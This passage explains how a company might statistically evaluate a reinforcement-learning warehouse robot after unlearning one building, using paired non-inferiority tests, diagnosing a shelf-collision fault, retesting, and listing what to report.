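The company runs the unlearned agent and each retrained agent for 20 episodes in each of the 200 layouts, using the same starting positions for every agent. Those positions need their own random-number generator, separate from the one the agent uses to choose actions. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) show in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that if agents use a shared generator and one draws more random numbers than another, the environments that follow can differ between them. Here that would happen whenever one robot took more steps than another.

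For each layout, the company subtracts the unlearned agent's success rate from the ten retrained agents' average. This gives 200 paired differences with a mean of 2.9 points and a standard deviation of 12. Reducing each layout to a pass or a fail first would be a mistake. Reveron-Fonseca found that evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned a task. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about a hundred training runs per design with that verdict, but only about ten with success rates.

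An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that there is no difference and looks for evidence against it. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is unacceptable. With L as the true average loss and a margin of 5 points, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: L \ge 5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: L < 5.$$

The agent passes if the data rule out H₀. To check this, the company calculates an upper bound on the loss, using a method whose bound falls below the true loss in only 5% of tests. With a mean difference of 2.9, a standard deviation of 12 and 200 layouts, the bound is

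$$2.9 + 1.645 \times \frac{12}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 4.3.$$

The bound of 4.3 is below 5, so the agent passes the overall test. Both regulators normally use a stricter standard, a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Replacing 1.645 with 1.96 raises the bound to 4.6, and the agent still passes. The bound also depends slightly on which ten retrained agents the company happened to train. If their overall success rates have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, including this uncertainty raises the bound from 4.3 to about 4.5.

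The distinction between the two tests matters most when there are few environments. Suppose the company had tested only five layouts and found the same mean and standard deviation. An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but the agent would fail the non-inferiority test because the upper bound would be about 14 points. From the ordinary test alone, the company might conclude that unlearning had done no harm. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) states that a non-significant result is not evidence that two methods are equivalent, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

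### The verdict

The table separates the near neighbours from the other unseen layouts. The standard deviation of the differences is about 15 points among the near neighbours and 7 among the others.

| Layouts | Number | Retrained | Unlearned | Loss, in points | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unseen | 200 | 91% | 88.1% | 2.9 | 4.3 | Pass |
| Near neighbours | 20 | 91% | 62% | 29 | 35 | Fail |
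| Others | 180 | 91% | 91% | 0 | 0.9 | Pass |

The agent succeeds in only 22% of episodes in Warehouse 7, so it has forgotten the building as agreed. It still succeeds in 95% of episodes in the retained layouts, compared with 96% for retrained agents. But it fails the evaluation as a whole because it did not pass in the near neighbours, which was also required.

The overall pass depends on how many near neighbours the company put in the test. They make up 10% of the layouts, so their 29-point loss becomes an overall loss of 2.9 points. If they had made up 20%, the overall loss would have been 5.8 points and the agent would have failed. The overall figure is therefore meaningful only if about one in ten of the buildings where the robots will work resembles Warehouse 7.

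The two-sided 95% interval for the overall loss runs from 1.2 to 4.6 points, so the agent is measurably worse than a retrained one, but by less than the margin. The FDA guidance lists this combination among the possible outcomes of a trial.

Whether the differences between layouts add uncertainty depends on which buildings the company wants to know about. *New Report*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population they represent. The 19 retained layouts are a fixed set because the company wants to know about those exact buildings. The 200 unseen layouts represent buildings the robots haven't visited, so the company has to allow for the chance that a different 200 would have given another result.

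### Finding the fault

The final test is over, so the company can now use its layouts to find out what went wrong. It calculates collision rates separately for single crates and for shelves, which are rows of three or more obstacles. Warehouse 7 and its near neighbours each have a long shelf. The table gives collisions per 100 encounters with an obstacle.

| Agent | Crates, near neighbours | Shelves, near neighbours | Crates, others | Shelves, others |
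|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained, average | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Unlearned | 2 | 38 | 2 | 3 |

The agent still goes round crates everywhere and round shelves in most buildings. It hits shelves only in layouts that resemble Warehouse 7.

This pattern suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, because something else about those layouts could be misleading the agent. Reveron-Fonseca describes a case where the obvious explanation was mostly wrong. An agent with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without, apparently because it could remember what it had seen. But a memory-free agent of the same size came within 3.3 points when he gave it the number of steps taken so far, so most of the advantage came from knowing the step count.

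The company therefore changes one thing at a time in each near neighbour. Moving one obstacle from the middle of the shelf to an empty cell raises success from 62% to 90%. Moving a crate instead raises it only to 63%, so the shelf is the problem.

The company then checks the states that the decremental method was protecting. Only 1% of them were beside a shelf, and none came from a layout like Warehouse 7, so the loss did not penalise changes in the agent's behaviour there.

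### Repair and retest

The company generates 30 more near neighbours and adds states beside their shelves to the protected sample. It then repeats the unlearning, starting from the original agent, because training the damaged one further could leave other faults in place. It uses the 100 tuning layouts to decide how much weight to give the new states.

Too much weight would also protect the agent's skill in Warehouse 7, which it is supposed to lose. The repair relies on the agent's input distinguishing that building from its neighbours.

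The retest uses 200 fresh layouts, this time with 50 near neighbours. Twenty were enough to detect a 29-point loss but too few to pass a good agent reliably. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 12 points, an agent with no loss would pass only a little over half the time with 20 near neighbours, but about 90% of the time with 50.

In the new near neighbours, the repaired agent succeeds in 89.5% of episodes and the retrained agents in 91%. The loss is 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 10 and an upper bound of 3.9, so the agent passes. In the other 150 layouts, the loss is 0.3 points and the bound is 1.2, so it passes the overall test too. Collisions with shelves in near neighbours fall to 3 per 100 encounters. Success in Warehouse 7 rises from 22% to 27%, which is still below the agreed limit of 30%.

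Passing on a second attempt is slightly weaker evidence than passing on the first. An agent whose true loss is exactly 5 points has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the company tested five such agents, each on fresh layouts, the chance of at least one passing would be 23%. The company should therefore report the failed test along with the successful one.

The result applies only to this agent. A claim about the unlearning method would require testing it on several original agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that when results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of about 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two reinforcement-learning methods takes 16 runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99.

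A few runs can also make results look more certain than they are. On two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval was narrower with three runs than with twenty because the first three happened to give similar results.

### Other patterns of results

The table shows the percentage of successful episodes for four other ways the first test could have turned out. The retained layouts are the 19 from training, and the unseen ones are the 200 in the final test.

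| Result | Warehouse 7 | Retained | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| All groups fall | 20 | 61 | 58 |
| Only unseen layouts fall, apart from Warehouse 7 | 22 | 95 | 70 |
| Nothing falls | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| Unseen layouts improve | 22 | 95 | 95 |

**Success falls in every group.** The agent has lost general skills, so its failure in Warehouse 7 is not evidence of selective forgetting. The generalisation gap would not reveal this damage, because it shrinks from 4 points to 3. The next step is to check the extra-training control. If its success rate also drops to about 60%, the training settings are at fault, and a smaller step size may solve the problem. If the control still does well, the forgetting itself caused the damage, and the company should stop it earlier or protect the other layouts more strongly.

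The agent fails in Warehouse 7, as intended, and still does well in the retained layouts, but the gap between retained and unseen layouts widens from 4 points to 25. If retrained agents still succeed in 91% of unseen episodes, the missing training data can't explain the loss. The method has probably preserved the agent's behaviour in the states it sampled without preserving the rules behind that behaviour. Sampling more states from the same 19 layouts may not help much. The company could instead preserve the agent's behaviour in states from newly generated layouts, as long as it keeps those layouts out of the final test.

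If no scores fall, unlearning has failed under the performance definition, because the agent still succeeds in 95% of episodes in Warehouse 7. Under the usual definition, the result is inconclusive, because the original agent and the retrained agents get similar scores there. The company would have to compare the agent's actions with those of retrained agents, or run a membership attack.

This test lacks what regulators call assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference that really exists. Without it, EMA warns, a non-inferiority test can make a worse treatment look acceptable. Similarly, if the warehouse robots had a generous limit of 500 moves per delivery instead of 40, an agent that kept bumping into shelves might still reach the target nearly every time. Running the random policy is a basic check of sensitivity, but running an agent with a known fault is a better one. For example,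 the company could make an agent ignore shelves in one episode in five and confirm that the test detects the drop in performance.

**Scores in unseen layouts improve.** This has at least three possible explanations. If the control also reaches 95%, the agent benefited from more training. If the control stays at 92% but retrained agents reach 95%, Warehouse 7 had probably taught the original agent a habit that hurt its performance in other layouts. If neither the control nor the retrained agents improve, the company may have picked the unlearned agent that scored highest of many in the final-test layouts, and it should test that agent again in new ones.

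The improvement can also hide damage. If the control reaches 99%, the unlearned agent has gained 3 points over the original but is 4 points behind an agent with the same amount of training. If the company planned only to show that the loss was acceptable, it shouldn't announce an improvement based on the same test. The EMA draft allows a trial to test for both, but only if the researchers planned this in advance and controlled the overall risk of error.

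### What to report

Medical researchers often leave out the reasoning behind the margin. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a review of published trials, found that nearly all of them stated a margin but only half justified its size. A report on reinforcement unlearning should state:

- which environment the agent had to forget, and what counted as forgetting;
- how many original, unlearned and retrained agents there were, and what the control was;
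- how many environments each group contained, and how the evaluator chose the near neighbours;
- the margin for each group, the reason for it, and when the evaluator fixed it;
- the number of episodes per environment, the time limit, and how agents chose their actions;
- each agent's results in each group, with the average paired difference, its confidence interval and the worst individual environments;
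- how often each agent broke the rules that matter, per encounter;
- every earlier attempt at unlearning that reached a final test, including the ones that failed.
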